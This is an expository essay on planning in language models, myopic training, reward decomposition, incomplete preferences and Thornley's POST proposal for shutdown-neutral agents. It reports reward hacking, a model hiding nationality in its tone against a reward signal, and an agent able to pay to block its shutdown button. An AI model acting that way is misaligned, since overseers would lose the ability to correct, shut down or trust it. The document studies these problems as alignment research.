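Planning a rhyming couplet means looking further ahead, because the rhyme comes at the end of the second line. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, described in Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break.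 In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Results from open models are mixed. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal numbers at the line break. They then replaced those numbers with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completed lines switched to the new rhyme on average across five pairs of poems, with individual pairs ranging from 40% to 90%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, even though the line break also contained the information. Llama is more than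 twice the size of Gemma, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Jacopin ran similar tests on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. Adding a word's feature there made the model start the new line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. Replacing everything the model had computed at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

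Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom shape the words before it to fit. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) claims to find evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement may be about where to look for planning. A model that keeps referring back to the last word of the first line has no separate plan at the line break, but it could still choose its words to fit the rhyme.

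### Plans without long-term goals

Training a model only to predict the next word can also lead it to plan a rhyme a whole line ahead, because the people who wrote its training text planned ahead. Poets choose the words of a line to lead up to its rhyme, so a model that can guess the rhyme will predict those words better. For example, a model that expects "rabbit" has a better chance of predicting "starving" just before it.

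None of the language-model studies tested whether a model would give a worse answer now to make its later answers easier. Doing so would be evidence of a goal beyond the next word, but not proof. Krueger's Q-learner gave up 0.5 reward at each step in a way that benefited the next step, even though nothing in it represented the future. Myopic behavior during training doesn't prove that an agent lacks long-term goals either, since Hubinger pointed out that an agent with such goals could still behave that way.

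MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks, but it can't remove a goal the model got elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, it may pursue hacks that this stage of training never encouraged. One of their mistakes shows that earlier tendencies can outlast a reward against them. In a run of the loan task under ordinary training, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summaries by reversing a sign. The model still left nationality out and hid it in the tone instead, probably because it tended not to mention nationality before this training.

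## When do parts with narrow objectives achieve what the whole would?

An agent trained with MONA looks only one step ahead, but it can choose as well as an agent with a full horizon if its overseer's estimates are accurate. Similarly, several narrow agents can together do what a single full agent would do, as long as each has the right information about the others. The information each needs depends on how they share control. They may vote on a single action, take turns, act side by side, or trade the right to act.

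### Adding up values

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Q-decomposition, a design that Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars introduced in 2003. It suits a system whose total reward is the sum of separate rewards, such as a robot that collects food and water. One sub-agent learns how much food each action will eventually bring, and another learns how much water. Both send their estimates, called Q-values, to an arbiter, which adds them for each action and takes the one with the highest total.

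Adding up the sub-agents' values for each action works better than asking each sub-agent for its favourite. Suppose a robot can collect 6 units of food, 6 of water, or 5 of each. The food agent would recommend the first option and the water agent the second. An arbiter that adds their values would choose the third, because both agents value it at 5, for a total of 10 rather than 6.

Sequential decisions are harder. Suppose the robot can stop now and collect 4 units of food and 4 of water. If it goes on, it reaches a fork where it must choose between 6 units of food on the left and 6 of water on the right. Stopping is worth 8 and going on is worth 6, so the robot should stop.

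Whether it does stop depends on how the sub-agents learn. In Q-learning, each agent values an action by assuming that the best action for its own reward will follow. The food agent therefore values going on at 6, because it assumes a left turn. The water agent also arrives at 6, because it assumes a right turn. The arbiter adds these up to 12 and sends the robot on, and the robot collects only 6. A method called Sarsa instead values an action by what the system really does next. If the robot always turns left at the fork, the estimates are:

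| | Food agent | Water agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Go on, with Q-learning | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Go on, with Sarsa | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Russell and Zimdars called this mistake the "illusion of control". According to *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they used a counterexample to show that Q-learning by each part can lead to a worse policy for the whole, and adopted a rule like Sarsa instead. The error follows from a simple inequality:

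max Q₁ + max Q₂ ≥ max (Q₁ + Q₂)

The left side is the total that the Q-learning agents expect at the fork, and the right side is what the robot can actually get there. The two are equal if one branch is best for both agents. Otherwise, the agents' total is an overestimate.

The food agent's only objective is to get food under both methods. But with Sarsa, its estimates account for which way the robot will turn, which can depend on the water. So a part can have a narrow objective without harming the whole, but only if its estimates accurately reflect what the whole will do wherever the parts disagree.

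Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. If every sub-agent sees the full state of the environment and evaluates the actions the arbiter will choose, the system converges to the same policy as a single learner trained on the total reward. This is because the sub-agents all evaluate the same future, so their values add up to the value of the total reward.

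Sarsa has a different flaw, which is that the random actions a system takes to explore affect the values it learns. If the robot tosses a coin at one fork in ten and otherwise turns left, the food agent learns a value of 5.7 for going on and the water agent learns 0.3. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues therefore use a rule in which each part evaluates the action with the highest total value across the parts, whatever the system did while exploring. They prove that each part's values then converge to the correct ones for the best overall policy.

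These guarantees assume that the objective of the whole is a sum. The objective of a firm that puts safety strictly before savings cannot be written this way, because large enough savings would outweigh any fixed penalty for an accident. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* handles such priorities by first changing the subtasks so that their values can be added without letting a lower-priority goal override a higher-priority one.

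### Systems that get stuck

The illusion of control can stop a system from acting. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a robot can take one of two rewards or wait, and taking either reward ends the episode. Suppose the rewards are a unit of food and a unit of water, and the discount factor is 0.9. Taking either is worth 1. The food agent values waiting at 0.9 because it expects to get the food one step later, and the water agent does the same for the water. Added together, these values make waiting appear to be worth 1.8. The same is true at every step, so the robot waits forever.

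This resembles the story of Buridan's ass, which dies because it can't choose between food and water. The ass could break its tie by tossing a coin, but a coin wouldn't help the robot, which gives waiting a higher value than either reward. A shorter horizon would help, because with a discount factor below 0.5, waiting is worth less than 1 and the robot takes one of the rewards.

Laroche and colleagues found the same pattern in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 75 places where fruit may appear and two ghosts that wander at random. The player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. The researchers gave each of the 75 places its own sub-agent, which received only the player's position and whether its fruit was still there.

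With Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It played almost perfectly with a factor of 0.4, and also with a factor of 0.9 when the sub-agents tried to predict what the system would actually do. None of the sub-agents could see the other fruit, so they had too little information for the convergence proof to apply, but the method still worked in every run.

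The short horizon worked less well when the rewards were noisy. With a short horizon, a distant fruit has so little value that a sub-agent can't distinguish it from noise. Sub-agents that predicted the system's behaviour did better, even when the noise in their rewards had 100 times the variance.

Sub-agents can also err by expecting too little control over later moves. In another version, each sub-agent assumed that all later moves would be random, which made being near a ghost seem more dangerous than it was. The player then kept so far from the ghosts that it often failed to collect the last fruit.

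Some tasks can't produce this kind of paralysis. Laroche and colleagues prove that a system never gets stuck if, for every sub-agent, no action is worse than losing one turn. Scheduling can meet this condition, since working on one job may only delay the others, but navigation doesn't, because a step towards one fruit may be a step away from another. Even a system that meets the condition may do its jobs in a poor order.

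Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar failure on a small grid with gold, cliffs and treasure. A program whose parts had learned independently stayed directly below the treasure, walking into the wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode immediately. The part responsible for treasure predicted that the program would collect it later anyway, while the part responsible for gold predicted that the program would collect the gold first. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that such a system can do "arbitrarily poorly" even with unlimited training.

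The illusion can also make a system accept the downsides of starting a plan that it won't finish. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes an agent that divides its decisions between moral theories. The agent can save people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man into its path, but it must first lie to the guard who protects him. With Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push. Q-learning estimates the lie's value to the theory that favours pushing as if that theory would also decide the next step, but the theory is outweighed at that step. A variant of Sarsa almost entirely removed this outcome.

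### Taking turns

The parts of a system may also take control one after another. A taxi program, for example, might run one part that fetches a passenger and then another that drives to the destination. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards for such a system. The system is hierarchically optimal if no other behaviour that fits the same division into parts gets more reward. It is recursively optimal if each part does its own task as well as possible, given how the parts it calls behave.

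In his example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one in as few moves as possible. Two doors connect the rooms. One part gets the robot out of the left room, and another takes it from there to the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one.

Suppose the robot is three moves from the upper door and one move from the lower door. The part that handles leaving the room chooses the lower door because it is closer. The whole trip then takes 1 + 6 = 7 moves, whereas the upper door would have taken 3 + 2 = 5. The system is recursively optimal because each part does its own task optimally, but it is not hierarchically optimal because the whole trip is longer than it needs to be.

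The solution is to penalize the first part according to the state in which it leaves things. If the penalty is 2 for the upper door and 6 for the lower door, the totals are 5 and 7, so the part takes the upper door. These penalties, called exit values, matter only if the part can finish in more than one way. With a single door, the remaining trip would add the same penalty whatever the part did.

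The purchasing department has the same problem, because it can complete an order whether the part arrives on time or late. If head office charges the department $300 for each late delivery, the expected cost of buying from the rival rises from $90 to $120, and the department returns to the regular supplier. But the right charge depends on the factory's stock, and is $300 only if there are no spare parts and zero if the warehouse is full.

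Exit values therefore bring back some of the complexity that the division was meant to remove. According to *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012), a system that ignores exit values may behave very badly, but they depend on rewards far outside the part's own task and may be hard to learn. Dietterich describes a method by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin that guesses the exit values, works out the best behaviour for each part, and uses the results to correct the guesses. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving it undivided.

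Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because each part can then learn its task regardless of what the system uses it for, and the system can reuse the part elsewhere. For example, it can use the same part for driving to a given address when it fetches a passenger and when it delivers them. In practice he assigned crude values to the states in which a part could finish, such as 0 for an acceptable state and −100 for any other.

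Even these are easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer makes the task in the right room end successfully when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most places in that room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot returns to the left room. The part in charge there sends it out again, and the robot goes back and forth forever while both parts keep succeeding.

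### Acting side by side

In many systems, each part controls its own action. *ICMAPE* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that gather information together, relies on a condition called individual–global maximisation, under which the group takes the best joint action if every agent takes the action to which it assigns the highest value. The condition holds if the group's value can be calculated from the agents' values and never falls when one of them rises.

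This plays much the same role as weak separability did for a single department. The restaurant guest, for example, prefers red wine with steak and white with fish. If the cook values steak over fish and the waiter values red wine over white, they choose the best meal. But if the kitchen runs out of steak and nobody tells the waiter, he still serves red wine with the fish.

A designer may also be able to choose what each part gets rewarded for. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed* defines a system as factored if, for every agent, a change in its behaviour satisfies

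g(new) ≥ g(old) exactly when G(new) ≥ G(old)

where g is the agent's private reward and G is the reward of the whole. A purchasing department that earns a bonus for low prices fails this test. Switching to the rival saves $10 on the price, which raises the bonus, but it costs the firm an expected $20.

The simplest way to align the parts with the whole is to give every part the whole's reward, for example by paying each department a share of total profit. But then a department can hardly tell what its own choices achieve. Suppose a department places one order a day and is comparing two suppliers, while the firm's daily profit typically varies by $5,000 for other reasons. If one supplier yields $20 more profit a day on average, the department would need more than 100,000 days with each before that difference was as large as the typical error in measuring it.

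David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer looked for private rewards that are factored but easier to learn from. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives a general form, the difference utility. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

private reward = G − D

where D depends only on what the other agents do. The agent can't change D, so subtracting it leaves the agent's ranking of its own actions as it was. A good choice of D also removes much of the noise. One version, the "wonderful life utility", sets D to the reward the whole would have received if the agent had taken some fixed default action.

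The department's default might be to buy from the regular supplier. The rest of the day's profit cancels out if it doesn't depend on this order. Buying from the rival then brings a private reward of $10 when the part arrives on time and −$290 when it is late, for an average of −$20. About 20 orders would now bring the typical error down to $20.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer found experimentally that private rewards of this type can do significantly better than giving every agent the total reward. But the noise rarely disappears completely. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a system generally can't both be factored and give every agent a reward that depends only on its own action. For instance, what the department gains or loses with the rival depends on how many spare parts the warehouse manager has kept.

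This reward is also less narrow than it looks. It leaves out what other departments achieve, but it counts every effect of the department's own orders on the firm, including delays on the factory floor. Calculating it requires an estimate of what the firm would have earned under the default. Path-specific objectives require a similar estimate, but they are designed to make an agent ignore some of its own effects.

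Aligned rewards also don't guarantee the best joint result. Suppose two workers each receive the full team reward for moving a table: 10 if both lift, -5 if only one lifts, and 0 if neither does. Neither will start lifting while the other rests. The definition of a factored system considers only changes by one agent at a time, so it can't rule out a bad outcome that only a joint change would improve.

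### Buying and selling control

So far, we have assumed that the parts report their values truthfully. That is reasonable for a program trained only to make accurate estimates, but a department that wants a bigger budget may exaggerate. A market makes exaggeration expensive because the highest bidder has to pay.

In Baum's Hayek machine, agents buy and resell the right to act. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, an agent at equilibrium does best by bidding the full value of that right and then taking the action with the highest long-run value.

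A market of this kind avoids the mistake at the fork. The agent in charge at the start can stop and collect 8, or go on and sell control at the fork. A food specialist and a water specialist would each pay up to 6 for control there, but only one of them can buy it. The seller therefore expects 6, not 12, and stops. Neither specialist has to predict the other's choice, because the price already reflects that only one of them can have control.

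*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* also reports a stronger result, that a Nash equilibrium produces the best policy for the whole when the market uses Vickrey auctions. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has no reason to bid more or less than control is worth to it.

However, the seller receives the full value only if there is enough competition among the bidders. Suppose one agent could earn 10 at the fork, while the next best could earn 6. The auction price is 6, so the agent in charge at the start stops and collects 8, even though going on would have earned 10. A second agent with the same skill, such as a copy of the best one, would raise the price to 10.

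An equilibrium result also doesn't show whether learning will reach the equilibrium. The Hayek machine that typically got stuck at a stack of five blocks had the right incentives, but learning hadn't produced the right rules.

In these markets, every agent has to value the whole situation, because it buys control of everything at once. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* proposes dividing the situation into separate goods. Agents could then be much narrower, just as a steelmaker needs to know the prices of iron ore and steel but can ignore the rest of the economy. But goods may be worth more together than apart, and finding prices that balance supply and demand for many goods is often computationally intractable. The paper assumes a procedure that finds these prices, and leaves open how to express standard learning problems in this form.

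### When division speeds up learning

In all these cases, a divided system can at best match a single agent that has learned the whole task perfectly. With limited time and data, as real learners have, a divided system may do better than a single agent.

Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, tested this on agents that had to keep their internal levels of several resources near targets, as an animal does with food and water. The agents moved around a grid whose squares held different amounts of each resource. They were rewarded for bringing their levels closer to the targets, so a resource was worth more to an agent that was low on it.

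One type of agent was a single neural network that learned from one overall measure of how well it was meeting its needs. The other had a separate network for each need, which learned only from that need's reward. The divided agents reached their targets faster and stayed closer to them after the environment changed. They also coped better as the number of needs increased.

The single learner needed random actions to explore, but the divided agents did not. For example, when the agent goes to a lake to drink, the part responsible for food also learns what there is to eat there, although it would not have chosen to go. Each part also has a simpler task, because it has to learn about only one need. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that similar advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves.

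An experiment by Laroche and colleagues separates how good an objective is from how easy it is to learn. They trained networks to estimate the value of positions on a 5 by 5 grid with five pieces of fruit, using 1,000 examples labelled with their correct values. With perfect estimates, the objective for the whole task led to much better play than the sum of separate values for each fruit, because that sum contains the illusion of control. But the networks learned the sum more easily, and they learned faster still when they estimated each fruit's value separately. When data is limited, a learner may therefore do better with a slightly wrong objective it can master than with the right one.

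The advantage disappears if the parts' assumptions about each other are wrong enough. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained programs to land a simulated spacecraft, with separate rewards for things like fuel, speed and a safe landing. Performance kept getting worse during training when each part learned as if it were in control, but the spacecraft landed safely and consistently when the parts learned from what the whole system would do.

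Dividing an agent into parts can also involve a trade-off that better predictions won't remove. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, studied agents that combine several value functions to explore without getting hurt, and found that making them safer made them less efficient. If a system gives more weight to a part that avoids harm, it will have fewer accidents but miss more of what the other parts could have gained.

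## Does a committee of narrow agents turn into a single utility maximiser?

In Q-decomposition, an arbiter adds up the sub-agents' values, so it can accept a loss of food for a larger gain in water. Many groups have no arbiter. For example, a chef and a manager who own a restaurant together may each have the right to block any change.

### Members with a veto

Suppose a system won't trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza, or a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one. The system isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would trade its mushroom pizza for a slightly larger pepperoni pizza, and this system still refuses.

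In 2019 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed modelling such a system as a committee. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The committee accepts a trade only if neither member loses. It will therefore trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but it will never swap one topping for the other.

The committee has incomplete preferences, meaning it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give unranked options equal utility. For example, the committee might prefer a large pepperoni pizza to a small one but not rank a mushroom pizza against either. Giving the mushroom pizza the same utility as each pepperoni pizza would make the two pepperoni pizzas equal. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013)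 note in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, although orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who have them.

A committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each complete ranking consistent with those preferences becomes the objective of one member. The members then all agree that one option is better than another exactly where the original preferences ranked it higher. Something similar holds under uncertainty. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from a standard set of axioms and finds that a set of expected utilities, instead of a single one, represents the remaining preferences.

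Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders can't easily pump money out of a market, but it may respond differently to the same offer after wealth moves from people who like one good to people who like another. He concluded that a market is a committee of utility maximisers rather than a single one, and suggested that human behaviour might be similar.

### Whether the members exist

One reader objected that people who describe the mind as made of parts usually mean more than gaps in its preferences. Wentworth agreed that a system can behave like a committee without containing one. For example, someone who won't swap one career for another may lack information or be unable to compare the two.

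The same preferences can be modelled as committees of different sizes. An agent might prefer a large pepperoni pizza to a small one and have no preference between either of them and a mushroom pizza. In the discussion of Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen counted five members for preferences of this shape, one for each complete ranking that fits them, including rankings with ties. Wentworth replied that two are enough, one who ranks mushroom above both pepperoni pizzas and one who ranks it below both. The two committees accept exactly the same trades, so we can't tell from a record of trades which of them is inside the system, or whether either is.

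Wentworth had an evolutionary reason to expect the committee's members to be real parts of a system. A committee of utility maximisers with vetoes never trades in a cycle, whatever its members want. A mutation that changes what one member wants therefore can't introduce a cycle, whereas almost any mutation might do so in a system built differently. This could make it easier for evolution to improve a committee step by step. He called this a conjecture and said the real test would be finding sub-agents inside bacteria or trained networks. The Sokoban experiments found competing routes inside a network, but no parts with conflicting objectives.

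### A contract between the members

Wentworth originally believed that a system with incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) and credited the AI researcher Nate Soares with the argument against it.

Suppose the restaurant's owners will have the chance to buy a new oven and to stay open later. The chef wants the oven and the manager wants the longer hours.

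| | Chef | Manager | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New oven | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Longer hours | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If they vote on each change separately, the manager vetoes the oven and the chef vetoes the longer hours, so both get 0. Signing a contract to accept both changes would give each of them 2, so vetoing both is a dominated strategy by each owner's own measure.

Under the contract, the restaurant makes the same decisions as a single owner who maximises the sum of the two gains. But many other single owners would also make those decisions. An owner who counted the chef's gains w times as much as the manager's would buy the oven if 3w is greater than 1 and extend the hours if 3 is greater than w. Any w between 1/3 and 3 therefore leads to both decisions. The two utility functions have no common unit, so they aren't enough to determine the right weight. Soares accepted that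 the members need something more, such as a shared idea of what is fair.

A contract can help even if only one of the changes will come up. If each is equally likely, a promise to accept either gives both owners an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. But if there is a 90% chance that the oven change will come up, the manager's expected gain is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so the manager won't sign.

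Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomising. When the owners sign, the chef gives up the veto over longer hours, and the manager has a 20% chance of losing the veto over the oven in a random draw. The chef expects to gain 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.44 and the manager expects to gain 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.12, so both sign. After the draw, the restaurant follows a fixed rule. If the manager lost the veto, it accepts either change. Otherwise it accepts only longer hours, as would a single owner who gave the manager's gains more than three times the weight of the chef's.

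Their own example uses pizza toppings. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John would veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that without John's veto, 10 evenings in 100 would end with anchovy instead of mushroom, and that without David's veto as well, 20 would end with pepperoni instead of anchovy. If John gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one half, then on average they eat anchovy as often as before, mushroom on 10 fewer evenings in 100, and pepperoni on 10 more. Both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

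Wentworth and Lorell argue that contracts can improve a system whenever it prefers one option to another and leaves a third unranked against both. Without such a trio, the options fall into ranked groups, with no preference between options in the same group, so a utility function can assign each group a number. Contracts would therefore keep improving the system until it became a utility maximiser. They present this argument as an intuitive sketch and leave a rigorous version to others.

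### What the contract needs

The owners must care about the future when they sign. If the decision about the oven comes up now and the decision about longer hours comes up one step later, the manager loses 1 now for a later gain worth 3γ, where γ is the manager's discount factor. The manager signs only if γ is above 1/3, so a strictly myopic manager, whose γ is 0, never signs.

The members in Wentworth and Lorell's model think ahead when they agree to terms but ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia" and suggest that it makes sense if something else, such as a designer, evolution or a training process, sets the terms. Narrow members could then act as one utility maximiser without any of them wanting to. But if Demski is right about what learning rewards, training would favour such terms only when the cost and the gain fall within the same episode.

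The owners also need a way to commit to the deal. Once the restaurant has the oven, the chef has gained 3 and would do best to veto the longer hours. A manager who expects this will veto the oven. A court can enforce a contract between the owners, but many systems have no equivalent. Wentworth gave the example of the pancreas and the thalamus, which compete for the body's energy but can't make side deals about it. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses, but he expected more capable agents to find ways to take the gains because they want them.

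Even an enforceable contract may cost more to arrange than it brings in, as Coase said of markets. Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent. Wentworth and Lorell challenge them by arguing that, if the economists are right, there are unclaimed gains, and someone could earn a share by designing the contracts. But designing them may usually cost too much.

If members disagree about which offers are coming, they may also find no terms that suit them all, although they could bet with each other on which ones will come. Since offers may differ from what anyone expected, Wentworth and Lorell think the members should probably agree on a policy for responding to news rather than on a fixed ranking.

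### Thornley on coherence arguments

The contract argument is one of a larger family. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley criticises "coherence arguments", which have this form:

1. According to certain theorems, an agent that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't follow dominated strategies.
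3. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will therefore behave like expected utility maximisers.

Thornley denies that there are any such theorems. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorem. He says the other theorems people cite, such as Leonard Savage's, don't show that breaking an axiom leads to dominated strategies either. Anyone defending the first step needs a separate argument for that claim, and money pumps are meant to provide one.

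Suppose a graduate has no preference between working as an accountant and as a musician, even if the pay for either job changes by $1,000. She has an accounting job at $51,000, swaps it for a music job, and then swaps that for an accounting job at $50,000. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the same work for less money.

A committee with vetoes never makes this mistake, because it refuses all swaps between unranked options, but this also makes it miss opportunities. If it starts with the $50,000 accounting job and could move to music and then to accounting at $51,000, it refuses the first move and never gets the raise. The contract argument relies on this weakness.

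Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that vetoing each trade separately is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades. It would rule out any sequence that was worse than another by at least one of the agent's utility functions and better by none, then choose freely among the rest. The graduate would then never end up with the worse of two accounting jobs when she could foresee a way to the better one.

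The restaurant example has four possible sequences. Accepting nothing gives (0, 0), the oven alone gives (3, −1), longer hours alone give (−1, 3), and both changes give (2, 2). Thornley's rule excludes only the first, because (2, 2) is better for both owners, and leaves the other three unranked. An agent that follows the rule can therefore avoid the dominated strategy without maximising the sum, which would require both changes.

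This is a good defence of a single agent with gaps in its preferences, but it helps real partners less. The manager has no reason to agree to a rule that might result in buying the oven without changing the hours. Of the three remaining sequences, only accepting both is better for each owner than keeping the vetoes. The contract argument is therefore stronger for separate agents with their own objectives than for one agent whose preferences merely look like a committee's.

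Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can compare gambles over the possible results instead, but it isn't obvious how an agent with gaps should rank gambles. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a consumer who can keep what she has, written (0, 0), or take a gamble between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). At even odds, she gains 1 of each good on average, so the gamble looks attractive, but she doesn't prefer either outcome to what she has.

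Under the principle of Negative Dominance, she shouldn't prefer the gamble if she prefers none of its outcomes. Given some natural assumptions about the gaps, the principle conflicts with independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better. An agent that accepts Negative Dominance can turn down an even chance of the oven or the longer hours without passing up anything it prefers. The restaurant's owners would still sign, because each has complete preferences and expects to gain 1.

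Thornley also showed that filling a gap in its preferences doesn't always help an agent that can't look ahead. Suppose that half the time, choosing music would lead to a better accounting offer later, and the other half, choosing accounting would lead to a better music offer. If the graduate always chooses the same career, she settles for the worse job in that career half the time. With foresight, she could choose whichever career leads to the better offer.

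### Petersen's rule

Petersen developed a similar policy into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each decision, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the plans that are still available.
2. It removes any plan that is worse than another on the list, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has removed.
3. From the rest, it removes any plan that a better one had already ruled out at an earlier decision.
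4. It picks any of the plans that are left.

The graduate with the $51,000 accounting job could move to music and then to accounting at $50,000. She rules out that plan at the start because staying where she is would be better. If she moves to music anyway, she no longer has the $51,000 job to compare against, and she has no preference between music and the $50,000 job. Step 2 would let her take either, but step 3 keeps her in music.

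Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as judged by its own preferences. The preferences can have gaps, but they can't contain a cycle in which the agent strictly prefers each option to the next. If the agent makes a new plan at each step, the proof also requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Newcomb's problem can break this condition, because the predictor responds to the agent's plan. The guarantee still holds there if the agent reasons backwards from its last decision.

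Resolute choice is an older way to avoid dominated strategies, in which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it even if it later prefers something else. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) considers its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem. Petersen's rule is less demanding because it never requires an agent to act against its current preferences. The earlier plan only decides between options that the agent doesn't rank, so the musician isn't resisting temptation when she turns down the $50,000 job.

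### Does the rule complete the agent's preferences?

No single utility function can account for everything an agent might do under the rule. If the graduate is offered accounting at $50,000, accounting at $51,000 or music at $30,000, she may take either of the last two. If she is offered accounting at $51,000, music at $30,000 or music at $31,000, she may take the accounting job or the better-paid music job. A utility function could explain the first result only by giving accounting at $51,000 the same value as music at $30,000. Music at $31,000 would then have a higher value than both, and she would never take the accounting job in the second case.

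Wentworth thought this missed the point. He argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so the rule makes completion happen immediately rather than preventing it.

Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will eat, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, and on another day it might walk to the water. So an observer can use complete preferences to describe what an agent does after it has chosen a plan, but not to predict which plan it will choose next time.

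Unforeseen options are a harder case. Suppose the graduate turns down an accounting job at $51,000 to become a musician, and later gets an unexpected offer of another at $50,000. An extended version of the rule forbids her to take it because she turned down a better-paid one. She now acts as if she preferred music to the $50,000 job, although she doesn't.

Petersen proved a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. Suppose the options divide into classes, such as accounting jobs and music jobs, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises there are, the agent can still choose freely among the best options in each class, so it always has at least as many free options as there are classes. The graduate may become unable to choose a poorly paid accounting job over music, but she can always choose freely between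 the best accounting job and the best music job.

### Neutrality about shutdown

Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to stop artificial agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with complete preferences is unlikely to be neutral about when it shuts down. Suppose it values shutting down today with $10 earned exactly as much as shutting down tomorrow with $20. If it could earn $21 by tomorrow, it would have a reason to delay. A preference gap can survive such changes, as the graduate's does when her pay changes by $1,000.

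He calls his proposal POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer $11 to $10 if it shuts down today in both cases, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, whatever they contain.

Thornley defines these preferences by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. To train an agent to choose this way, he gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before. In 2025 he and his co-authors reported that the method worked in simple reinforcement learning agents.

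He also argues that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the chance of each length. Suppose an agent can spend $1 to block its shutdown button:

| | Earned if it shuts down today | Earned if it shuts down tomorrow | Chance of shutdown today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $10 | $20 | 50% |
| Block the button | $9 | $19 | 1% |

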